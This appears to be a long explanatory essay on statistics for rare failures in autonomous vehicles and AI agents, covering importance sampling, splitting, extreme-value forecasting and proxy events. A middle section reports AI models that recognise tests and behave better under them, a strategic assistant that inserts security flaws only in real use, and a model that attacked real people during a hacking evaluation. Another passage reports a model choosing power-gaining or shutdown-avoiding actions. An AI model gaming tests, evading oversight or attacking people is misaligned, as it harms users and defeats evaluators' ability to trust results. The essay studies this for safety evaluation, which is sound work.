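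Waymo's comparison with human drivers has a gap of this kind, because it covers surface streets but not freeways. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had opened freeway driving in five of its operating areas. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5, 2026. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

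California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways on November 11. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had involved no collisions or injuries, then stopped freeway rides in every market. This was its second freeway halt of the year in California, according to Potter (2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

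Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes was measured on other roads, so the ban doesn't contradict it. These incidents wouldn't have shown up in a freeway crash rate either, because nobody crashed. If Waymo had driven, say, 3 million freeway miles without a serious crash, the upper bound on its serious crash rate would be one per million miles, about five times the human rate on the city streets it serves. The three cars ran similar software and met the same closure, so they also count for less than three separate mistakes.

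Even among surface streets, a record from one place may be a poor guide to another. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) studied 648 Waymo crashes of all severities over an estimated 116 million miles in four cities. Crash rates ranged from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. Jang used a credibility model, an insurance method that gives a city's own record more weight as its mileage grows and otherwise relies on the other cities. Before any driving in Miami, the model's 95% interval for the city ran from 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles.

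The interval is so wide partly because the sample size for predicting a new city is four cities, however many miles Waymo drives in each. In Jang's simulations, it took about twelve cities to show reliably that matching a new city to similar ones predicts better than a simpler comparison of their features. The model's central estimates are less trustworthy than its uncertainty estimates, because those for Miami, Boston and Denver are all below 1.2, less than half the rate in the safest of the four cities it learned from.

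For AI agents, the system tested often differs from the one deployed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young object to safety tests that describe a situation to a language model in a few sentences and ask what it would do. An agent is the same model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It receives a stream of emails, files and chat messages and has to pick out the important fact itself, whereas a short test description makes the moral problem obvious. It also acts through many small steps, most of which look harmless.

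Experiments they cite, which they describe as preliminary evidence, found that models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents. The size of the difference probably varies by model and task. But a company can't assume that 520 clean answers from a chatbot provide as much evidence as 520 runs, or even 50, of an agent built on it.

### Updates that change the system

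Phil Koopman told Zipper that driverless-car companies should "reset the odometer" on their incident data after major software updates, because a bad update could make a safe car dangerous overnight. Henry Liu doubted that a record pooled across versions 1.0 to 3.0 of a system could be fairly compared with the human record. Trent Victor of Waymo answered that every major update goes through rigorous testing and a readiness review, including real driving and simulation.

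Victor's reply is a reason to expect few bad updates, but we can't use it to work out how many miles driven on an old version should count for a new one. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings suggested that a flawed update might have been the cause, and Waymo did not directly address the possibility.

If each major update resets the mileage count, the time needed to complete a new count depends on the severity of the harm. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week. At its present injury rate, it would need about 1.7 million miles after an update, or three days, for a 90% chance of showing again that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. For serious-injury crashes, it would need about 14 million miles without one, or three and a half weeks. For fatal crashes, it would need about 168 million miles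 without one, or 42 weeks. A company that made a major update every three months could follow Koopman's rule for injuries, but each update would restart the count for deaths before it was finished.

A complete reset also throws away evidence that an update can't affect. The company with the payment agent would still know how often two customers have the same name, how many errors its clerks make, and which kinds of invoice arrive only in December. It could also run the new version on the 300,000 invoices from the old trial. Wherever both versions choose the same account and amount, the old result still holds. If they differ on 600 invoices, staff need to check only those. Reusing old cases works less well for a car or an agent that takes many steps, because after the first different action the old recording no longer shows what would have happened next.

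Past updates are evidence too, if each one counts as a trial. Suppose a developer has made 20 major updates and none has raised the rate of severe failures. Solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 14%, at 95% confidence, on the share of updates that raise it. But the developer must also be able to tell that none of the 20 did, and it usually can't tell for the rarest failures.

Jang tries to estimate how much risk changes between versions by adding a separate effect for each one to the credibility model, which is a sensible way to give old miles partial credit. But Jang estimated mileage by city, not by version, so a version with few crashes might be safer or might have driven less. Companies could resolve this by publishing mileage for each version.

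### Systems that behave differently under test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and temporarily cut the car's emissions. Repeating the test would have produced more clean results. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to show that a system can defeat a test this way without consciousness or desires.

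In their example, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and releases it for 10,000 uses only if every test is clean. The assistant has an even chance of being misaligned, which here means that it inserts security flaws into its code. An aligned assistant never does this.

If a misaligned assistant inserts a flaw in 1% of tasks regardless of the circumstances, it passes a trial of 1,000 tasks with probability 0.99^1000. A clean result then cuts the odds that the assistant is misaligned from even to about 1 in 23,000. This is the same reasoning as Kaur's likelihood ratio, assuming that an acceptable system never fails.

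The result depends on the 1% being fixed. If a misaligned assistant can recognise every test, it can write secure code in all 1,000 and insert flaws in all 10,000 real tasks. Aligned and misaligned assistants then pass equally often, so a pass leaves the odds even.

Suppose instead that the tests are perfect copies of real work, and that a misaligned assistant inserts flaws at whatever rate p gets the most of them into use. It has to pass first, so the quantity to maximise is

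(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − p = 1000p, so p is 1/1001. The assistant passes 37% of the time and then inserts about ten flaws in 10,000 uses. A clean result lowers the probability that it is misaligned only from 50% to 27%. The tests still help, because without them a misaligned assistant would insert 10,000 flaws instead of about ten. Doubling the number of tests would halve the flaws and leave the chance of passing at 37%.

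That benefit disappears if the assistant can sometimes tell that a task is real. Suppose one real task in 100 contains something that no test could contain, such as a reply from a person whom the assistant can verify. The assistant's best strategy is then to write secure code until it sees such a sign. It passes every test, however many the company runs, and inserts about 100 flaws in real work. Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating numbers from such simple models as predictions. Their calculations also assume that testers recognise every flaw they see, which is optimistic for subtle security faults.

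Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

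An assistant may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it without acting differently. If a misaligned assistant behaved well in 96% of tests because it had recognised them, and inserted flaws at the usual 1% rate in the rest, 1,000 tests would provide only as much evidence as 40. Finding no flaws would lower the probability that it was misaligned from 50% to 40%. If it recognised only 43% of the tests, 570 would remain, and the probability would fall to about 1 in 300. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how often awareness changes behaviour, which the 96% figure doesn't measure.

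Anthropic's investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit's failure rate for the effect of awareness.

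*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured the change. Models were given a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating, with or without a line in the prompt stating that the task was part of a benchmark. Adding the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. A tester who saw only the labelled task would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate on the unlabelled one by a factor of about five. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the difference between the two models is real, it also shows that an update can change how much such a label affects a model's results.

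A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

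Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against discounting such an attack as something that would happen only in a test, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A harmful run is still evidence of danger even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

### When a few losses make up most of the total

Calculating the expected harm requires knowing the average severity of failures as well as their rate, and that average is hard to estimate when a few events account for most of the loss. The payment agent's batch error, which costs $50 million and happens once a year on average, raises the expected loss from $2 million a year to $52 million. But the company loses only about $2 million in the 37% of years without a batch error, and at least $102 million in the 26% of years with two or more. By the formula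 Kalra and Paddock used for deaths, measuring the rate of batch errors to within 20% would require observing 96 of them, which would take about 96 years.

That calculation at least assumes that every batch error costs the same. Real losses may have no typical size. Suppose each failure costs at least $1,000, and the chance that it costs more than x dollars is

(1,000 / x)^1.2

This is a Pareto distribution, a common model for quantities such as insurance claims and wealth. Half of the losses are below $1,800, but the average is $6,000. The largest 1% of losses, those above $46,000, make up 46% of the total. One loss in 10,000 exceeds $2.2 million, and such losses make up 22% of the total.

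A trial usually misses the largest losses, so its average loss is too low. Half of all trials with 100 failures contain no loss above about $63,000, and the average in those trials is about $3,400, little more than half the true figure. With 10,000 failures, half of all trials contain no loss above $2.9 million, and their average is about $4,800. At 100 failures a year, the company would need a century to collect that many. The usual margin of error doesn't account for this, because it relies on the standard deviation of the losses, which is infinite for this distribution. If the exponent were 1 instead of 1.2, the average would be infinite too, and the measured average would tend to keep rising as long as the company kept records.

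A known maximum loss makes the problem manageable. After n clean payments, the expected loss per payment is at most about 3/n times the maximum loss, at 95% confidence. After 10 million clean payments, that limit is $15 per payment if the maximum loss is $50 million, and 30 cents if it is $1 million. The payment agent can't lose more than the money and credit in the accounts it can reach, so the company can get the maximum from its bank. Nobody can look up the maximum loss for an agent that might publish a customer's secrets, and without a known maximum, even a billion clean runs put no limit on the expected harm.

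## Searching for rare failures and extrapolating to them

Showing that the batch error occurs in at most one in 10 million payments takes about 30 million test payments without an error, because a random payment hardly ever contains anything that could cause it. Testers who know what makes a failure likely can use fewer payments by creating those conditions far more often than they occur in real business, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the difference.

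### Importance sampling

The clearest example of the correction is the animal classifier that recognised 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy depended on the mix of test pictures. Wiesbrock instead weights the two figures by Germany's ratio of cats to dogs, about four to three, which gives 90.7% whatever mix the tester used.

Importance sampling applies the same correction to rare failures. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test, and let f(x) be 1 if the agent fails on the case and 0 if it doesn't. The real failure rate is

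μ = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × f(x) × p(x)/q(x)

The right-hand side is an average over test cases, so a tester who draws n cases from q can estimate it as

estimate = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The weight of a case x is p(x)/q(x). If a case is 500 times as common in the test as in real use, a failure on it counts as 1/500 of a failure.

Suppose one real payment in 1,000 goes to a supplier that has just changed its bank account, and the agent misdirects 1% of these. That alone produces the rate of 1 in 100,000. A tester runs 10,000 payments, half of them to suppliers with newly changed accounts, and gives each payment in that half a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. About 50 of these 5,000 payments go wrong, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, give or take 28%. At $1.84 a run, the test costs $18,400. Finding 50 failures among ordinary payments would take five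 million runs and cost $9.2 million.

### Failures that the test distribution misses

The formula is correct only if the test can produce every kind of case on which the agent might fail. Suppose the agent also mishandles refunds, which adds another 1 in 100,000 to its failure rate, and the tester didn't think to include refunds in the test. The estimate is still 1 in 100,000, half the true rate, with the same 28% margin, so nothing in the results would alert the tester to the omission.

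Including a few cases of every kind removes this bias, but most of the difficulty of estimating the failure rate remains. Suppose the second fault can affect any payment that doesn't involve a changed account, and misdirects 1 in 100,000 of them. The test contains 5,000 such payments, each with a weight of about 2. In 95% of tests none of them fails, and the estimate is about 1 in 100,000. In nearly all the rest one fails, which raises the estimate to about 21 in 100,000. The estimates average to the true rate of 2 in 100,000 over many tests, but almost no single test gives that result.

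Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts. As a fraction of the true rate squared, it is

(1/n) × ((1 − r)/r + D/r)

where r is the share of test cases that fail. D measures how unevenly the test covers the failures, and is zero if the test makes every kind of failure more common by the same factor. With only the changed-account fault, r is 0.005 and D is 0, so the standard error is 14% of the true rate. Adding the thinly spread fault raises D to about 250 and the standard error to over 200%. But a tester has to work out the standard error from the failures that occurred, and in 95% of tests they would all be changed-account failures, so the tester would still report 14%. Yang and colleagues accordingly warn that observed weights can't certify coverage of failures that nobody has observed.

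A careful tester would therefore put a separate upper bound on the rate of failures from all causes other than the suspected one. Here that bound is 3/5,000, or 60 in 100,000. A trial of 10,000 random payments without a failure would have given 30 in 100,000. The tester measured one fault precisely by concentrating on account changes, but this doubled the bound on all the others.

### Splitting a failure into likelier steps

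Many severe failures happen only after several things have gone wrong in turn. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the stages that a run must pass through, and the last stage, A_K, is the failure itself, then

P(failure) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A_K given A_K−1)

Each factor can be large enough to measure even when the product is tiny. Suppose the batch error happens only when an instruction is ambiguous (1 payment in 1,000), the agent misreads it (1 time in 100), and the agent then fails to notice that the total looks wrong (1 time in 100). The error would occur in 1 payment in 10 million.

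The company can get the first factor from its records. For the second, testers start 10,000 runs with an ambiguous instruction and see about 100 misreadings. They save the state of each misread run and start 100 copies from it, and about 100 of the 10,000 copies send the payments. The two experiments take 20,000 runs and cost at most $36,800, compared with $55 million for the clean payments. The estimate is less precise than one from 10,000 independent runs, because copies of the same misreading tend to end the same way.

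Testers have to measure each factor on runs that really reached the previous stage. An agent that checks a fresh batch may overlook a wrong total only 1 time in 100, but an agent that has just misread the instruction might accept it half the time, because the total matches its misreading. The failure rate would then be 1 in 200,000, fifty times higher than the product of the separately measured factors.

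Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, model car accidents as a chain of this kind. A hazard appears, the car detects it in time, late or not at all, and the hazard then either passes or ends in a crash. Recorded human driving provides data for the early steps. In these recordings, cars travelling fast between junctions had to brake about 171 times per hour, so hazards are easy to count. By their figure, German drivers have about one accident in 100,000 hours. To match that rate, a car could let only one such hazard in 17 million end in a crash. Nearly all the rarity therefore comes from the later steps, where a developer has to measure how often the car overlooks a hazard and what happens next. The basic model also leaves out accidents that occur when the car doesn't need to brake.

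### Simulated traffic that attacks the test car

Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues applied importance sampling to test-track driving in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. Liu is the Michigan researcher who later criticised the evidence on Waymo.

In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the cars around the test vehicle mostly drove as people do in recorded traffic. At critical moments, a neural network raised the probability that one of them would do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The simulation recorded each manoeuvre's natural and raised probabilities, so the researchers could weight every crash by the ratio of the natural probability to the raised one. Training the network was also a rare-event problem, because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from. The researchers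 cut those moments out of the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is why they call the method "dense".

They then drove a real automated car around a highway test track and an urban one while feeding simulated traffic to its software. The method evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would have. If the same speed-up applied to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for, 2,750 to 275,000 miles would be enough.

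The natural probabilities came from a traffic model fitted to human driving data, so the result is a crash rate in the model's traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as drivers in the model, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes is half what it should be. These errors multiply when a crash involves several manoeuvres, so a model that makes each of five manoeuvres 20% too rare underestimates the crash rate by about a factor of three. The model also leaves out situations missing from the recordings, such as the power cut that stopped Waymo's cars across San Francisco.

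Later work by the same group tried to make the traffic more realistic by using a learned model that reproduced real crash rates and crash types as well as ordinary driving. In 2024, Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, proposed a two-part safety assessment for driverless cars, with a test of basic skills followed by accelerated testing of this kind. But road data remained the main evidence. In 2026, Liu and others argued about Waymo's safety in terms of miles driven and crashes reported.

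### Rare outputs of language models

The probability of a rare failure is easier to estimate for language models than for traffic, because a developer with access to a language model can calculate the exact probability it gives to any output. The developer needs a model of the outside world only to estimate the probability of the inputs.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, removed that difficulty too by specifying the inputs themselves. They gave three small language models random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words or Python code, and asked how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of one). The chosen tokens appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They measured these frequencies by running about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, but allowed each estimation method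 only about 65,000.

Two of their methods use importance sampling. They look for inputs that make the model more likely to output the target token, sample more of those, and weight the results. The other two record the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to it, and extrapolate to the region where the model would output the target token, without searching for a failure. The better of these two splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

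The table converts their squared errors for the largest of the three models into a typical factor by which an estimate was wrong.

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling that changes inputs as a whole | 5-fold |
| Importance sampling that treats each token separately | 7-fold |
| Recombining parts of the internal activity | 9-fold |
| Fitting a bell curve to the target token's score | 12-fold |
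| Giving the same guess for every token | 14-fold |

These figures make the methods look better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the raw estimates with a formula fitted to known answers, which nobody would have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, introduced a score that does not need this adjustment. On the same test, importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens and so returned zero. The recombination method overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of splitting applied to internal activity, was less biased, but its estimates varied more. The ranking of the methods depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalised. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, as one would for a severe harm, the recombination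 method did better than theirs.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question, where the answer is longer than one token. The researchers made an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model repeatedly, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

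Those probabilities depended heavily on wording. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues put the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 at about one in a million. For one of 25 ordinary rewordings of that question, the chance was 19%. A developer who measured only the original wording, however precisely, would have underestimated the risk from that rewording by a factor of about 200,000.

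Yang and colleagues retrain a copy of the model to favour the rare event, which lets them estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates typically fall within a factor of 15 of the true probability, using 128 samples after training. They present the method as a step towards measuring how often agents delete databases or make irreversible payments. But they tested it on whether two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, would write particular words or profanity in passages of at most 50 tokens, because they could check those probabilities independently. For single words rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation used for training. The gain was smaller for more complex events. It was at most 11-fold when the event required three words in any order,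 and plain sampling was more efficient for the more common combinations.

An agent's run is much longer than 50 tokens, and its weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the copy gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the original does, the run's weight is about 1/21,000. Small differences between runs can therefore make a few runs dominate the estimate.

Splitting avoids these ratios because every token comes from the original model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the model partway through its answers and copy the ones that look likely to fail. Suppose 10 of 100 half-written stories look likely to turn toxic. The method copies those 10 to make 50 and thins the other 90 to 50. The first 50 still represent 10% of the total, so each counts for 0.2%, and each of the other 50 counts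 for 1.8%. If four of the first 50 turn toxic and no other story does, the estimated rate of toxic stories is 0.8%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however testers group the stories, though a poor grouping makes it noisier. Testers could copy half-finished agent runs in the same way, provided they can also copy the files, accounts and messages the agent is using.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries in a test

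All the methods so far measure how likely a failure is when testers have already described the failure and chosen the inputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask what a test of 1,000 queries shows about the worst query among 100,000.

They start from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that the model responds to it with a given bad behaviour. One response gives only a yes or a no, but the elicitation probability shows how close a query came. The forecast then takes four steps:

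1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query, and convert each to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
3. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
4. Convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

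The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values follow the Gumbel distribution, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records.

In practice, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst query's elicitation probability by a constant. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If that trend continues, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. On that trend, a developer whose worst query in 1,000 tests failed once in 10,000 attempts would expect the worst of 100,000 deployment queries to fail about once in 60.

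Jones and colleagues tested this on queries asking Claude models for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows each method's average error as a factor.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
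| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 20-fold | 320-fold |

The errors varied widely around the 50-fold average. Forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method did better with more data, and 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. It underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

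In another experiment, more relevant to agents, Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions for a job, such as health assistant) and had it choose between two actions, one of which would gain it power or keep it from being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of that choice were off by only about 15% on average, but by about 55% when no test prompt had made the model more likely than not to choose it. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

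For the worst query, they extrapolated from 100–1,000 test queries to 10,000–90,000, a factor of at most 900. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking this was too expensive. Extrapolating from 1,000 test payments to the payment agent's 10 million a year would be a factor of 10,000, well outside the range they tested.

The extrapolation also assumes that the worst queries in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst ones in the test. An agent that deletes duplicate records may fail slightly more often as names become more alike, and the straight line would capture that. But a father and son with the same name and address could be a different kind of case, where the agent nearly always fails. If the 1,000 test records include no such pair, the ten highest scores contain no information about that failure.

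Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches by using importance sampling to measure the elicitation probabilities and then predicting the worst case on unseen queries. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. They took 309 questions with 25 rewordings each, and randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to evaluation and 70% to deployment. The deployment set was therefore only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and nearly every question in it would also have appeared in the evaluation set with different wording.

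### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

In an adversarial search, people or programs look for an input that makes a system fail. Suppose a program tries 10,000 doctored invoices on the payment agent, and the agent sends money to the wrong account for 100 of them. That 1% failure rate applies to the program's invoices. To estimate the rate for real ones, testers need to know how likely the program was to produce each invoice and how likely a real supplier is to send it. Wu and Hilton similarly note that red-teaming can be used to estimate a probability if testers can compute the ratio of these two likelihoods for each input. Testers can't get that ratio from an expert who writes invoices by hand.

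Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, likewise distinguish estimating how often rare events happen from exploring what they are like. A search can mislead people who read it as an estimate. As Jones and colleagues note, it can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and it can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. A search that finds nothing doesn't give an upper bound on the failure rate, because the rule of three requires trials that resemble real use.

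Estimation can also succeed where search is hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen string, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

The two work well together when testers can count the cases a search uncovers. Suppose a search shows that when a father and son share a name and address, the office agent deletes one of their records 90% of the time. The failure rate from this fault is 9 in 100,000 if such pairs turn up in one deletion in 10,000, but only 9 in 10 million if they turn up in one in a million. The company can find out how often they turn up by searching its database for records with the same name and address but different dates of birth.

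Counting failures in ordinary use doesn't give a reliable rate when someone is trying to cause them. *SCARCE* (2026), a splitting method for estimating how often users get a chatbot to break its safety rules, takes the fraction of users who are attackers as an input. The operator can only guess at that fraction before release, and if attackers cause nearly all the violations, doubling it roughly doubles the estimated rate. Honest suppliers might not send a particular doctored invoice once in a billion payments, but a fraudster who discovers that it works will keep sending it. If somebody could profit from a failure, finding it is reason enough to fix it or withhold the permission, however rare it is in ordinary use.

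## Counting milder events in place of severe ones

Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match human drivers on deaths, but only 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that they match them on crashes. In a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) suggested that crashes might be the better target. Seat belts and air bags stop most crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them.

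A proxy event is a milder, more frequent event that testers count in place of a rare severe one. It works through a simple product:

severe failure rate = rate of milder events × share of them that turn severe

American roads in 2013 had one death for every 174 reported crashes. If driverless cars have the same ratio, a fleet that matches the human crash rate also matches the human death rate.

The testers have to know beforehand what share of crashes are fatal. Suppose they see M crashes in n miles and none is fatal. The crash rate is about M/n, and by the rule of three at most 3/M of the crashes are fatal. Multiplying the two gives 3/n, the same upper bound on the death rate they would get without counting crashes. The share therefore has to come from another source, usually the record of human drivers. Bishop's argument is a good reason to use the human share for people inside the car,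 but a weaker one for pedestrians. Pedestrians have no seat belts, and the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco made a pedestrian's injuries worse by moving after the collision.

### What medicine requires of a proxy

Drug researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as cholesterol, because the outcome they care about takes years to appear. For a long time they assumed that hormone replacement therapy would protect women's hearts, since it lowers cholesterol and people with low cholesterol have less heart disease. A randomised trial then found that a combined hormone therapy increased cardiac events. Statins, which also lower cholesterol, do prevent cardiac events.

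Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, show that a proxy can mislead in this way even if it correlates perfectly with the outcome among the treated patients and also among the untreated ones. What matters is whether the relation is the same in both groups. This condition is the Prentice criterion, and for a severe failure that follows a milder one it becomes

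P(severe, given a milder event and the system) = P(severe, given a milder event)

The share of milder events that turn severe must not depend on who or what made the mistake, or else testers need to know the share for the system they are testing. Kaur applies the same condition to AI evaluations, where a proxy has to predict the severe outcome in the setting where people will use the system.

Suppose the company compares the payment agent with the clerks it would replace. This time the clerks also misdirect one payment in 100,000, but the company doesn't know either rate, so it counts wrong account numbers instead. The bank rejects most of these before any money moves.

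| Per 10 million payments | Clerks | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong account numbers entered | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that the bank accepts | 1% | 2% |
| Payments to the wrong account | 100 | 100 |

Clerks mostly mistype digits, which tends to produce an account number that doesn't exist. The agent seldom mistypes, but it sometimes copies a real account number that belongs to someone else, so a larger share of its errors get past the bank. The agent makes half as many errors as the clerks, but that share is twice as large, so it loses the same amount of money. If the share were three times as large, the agent would misdirect 50% more payments than the clerks, though its error count would still make it look twice as accurate.

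A trial would show that the agent enters fewer wrong numbers than the clerks long before it showed that the bank accepts a larger share of them. If the company knows the clerks' rates, about 20,000 payments give it an 80% chance of showing the lower error rate. The same chance of showing the higher acceptance rate requires about 925 of the agent's errors, which takes 1.85 million payments.

Baker and Kramer found a similar pattern in a trial of finasteride, a prostate drug. Men who took it were less likely to develop prostate cancer but more likely to have high-grade tumours, which are more often fatal. Follow-up published in 2019 found no excess of prostate cancer deaths among them, so tumour grade was an unreliable proxy too.

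The share also differs between AI systems. In Khurdi's test of office agents, only 2 of 20 damaging runs by the three main models changed the status of the unapproved request, but at least four of Claude Opus 4.6's five damaging runs did. For Waymo's cars, about one in 61 injury crashes was serious, compared with one in 18 for human drivers. Counting only injury crashes would therefore have underestimated how much better the cars were than people at avoiding serious crashes.

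### Near misses on the road

Traffic engineers often measure time to collision to judge whether a junction is dangerous without waiting years for enough crashes. This is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres a second has a time to collision of 2 seconds, and a crash is a time to collision of zero.

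Engineers record the shortest time in each encounter, fit a curve to the closest calls and extend it to zero. The method comes from extreme value theory, which Jones and colleagues also used to forecast the worst query to a language model. Among encounters that come within c seconds of a collision, the estimated share that end in a crash is

(1 + ξc/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets how widely the times spread and ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. Scaling up from the hours observed then gives a number of crashes per year.

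*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) tried this at five junctions in Leeds, using simulated drivers trained on more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. The researchers simulated five separate hours at each junction and averaged the five predictions. The average fell within the 95% interval for the real crash rate at all five junctions, but the intervals were wide because each junction had only one to eight crashes in three years. One interval ran from 0.01 to 1.86 crashes a year. When the researchers pooled the five hours before fitting the curve, only three of the five predictions fell within the intervals. At one junction the pooled curve stopped at about 0.2 seconds, which implies that a crash there is impossible, although police had recorded two.

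Small changes in the curve's shape greatly change the estimated share of crashes. With c at 1.4 seconds and σ at 0.4, moving ξ from −0.20 to −0.25 cuts it from 1 in 410 to 1 in 4,100, and at −0.29 it is zero. At one of the Leeds junctions, repeats of the same simulated hour gave values of ξ from −0.29 to −0.53. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, reasonably concludes that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking dangers but not for measuring absolute risk.

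Even so, near misses were a much better guide than the simulation's own crashes. Three junctions had no simulated crashes. Another had 27 in five hours, equivalent to 47,304 a year, but the real junction had only eight crashes in three years. The recordings that the simulated drivers learned from contained many close calls but probably very few crashes.

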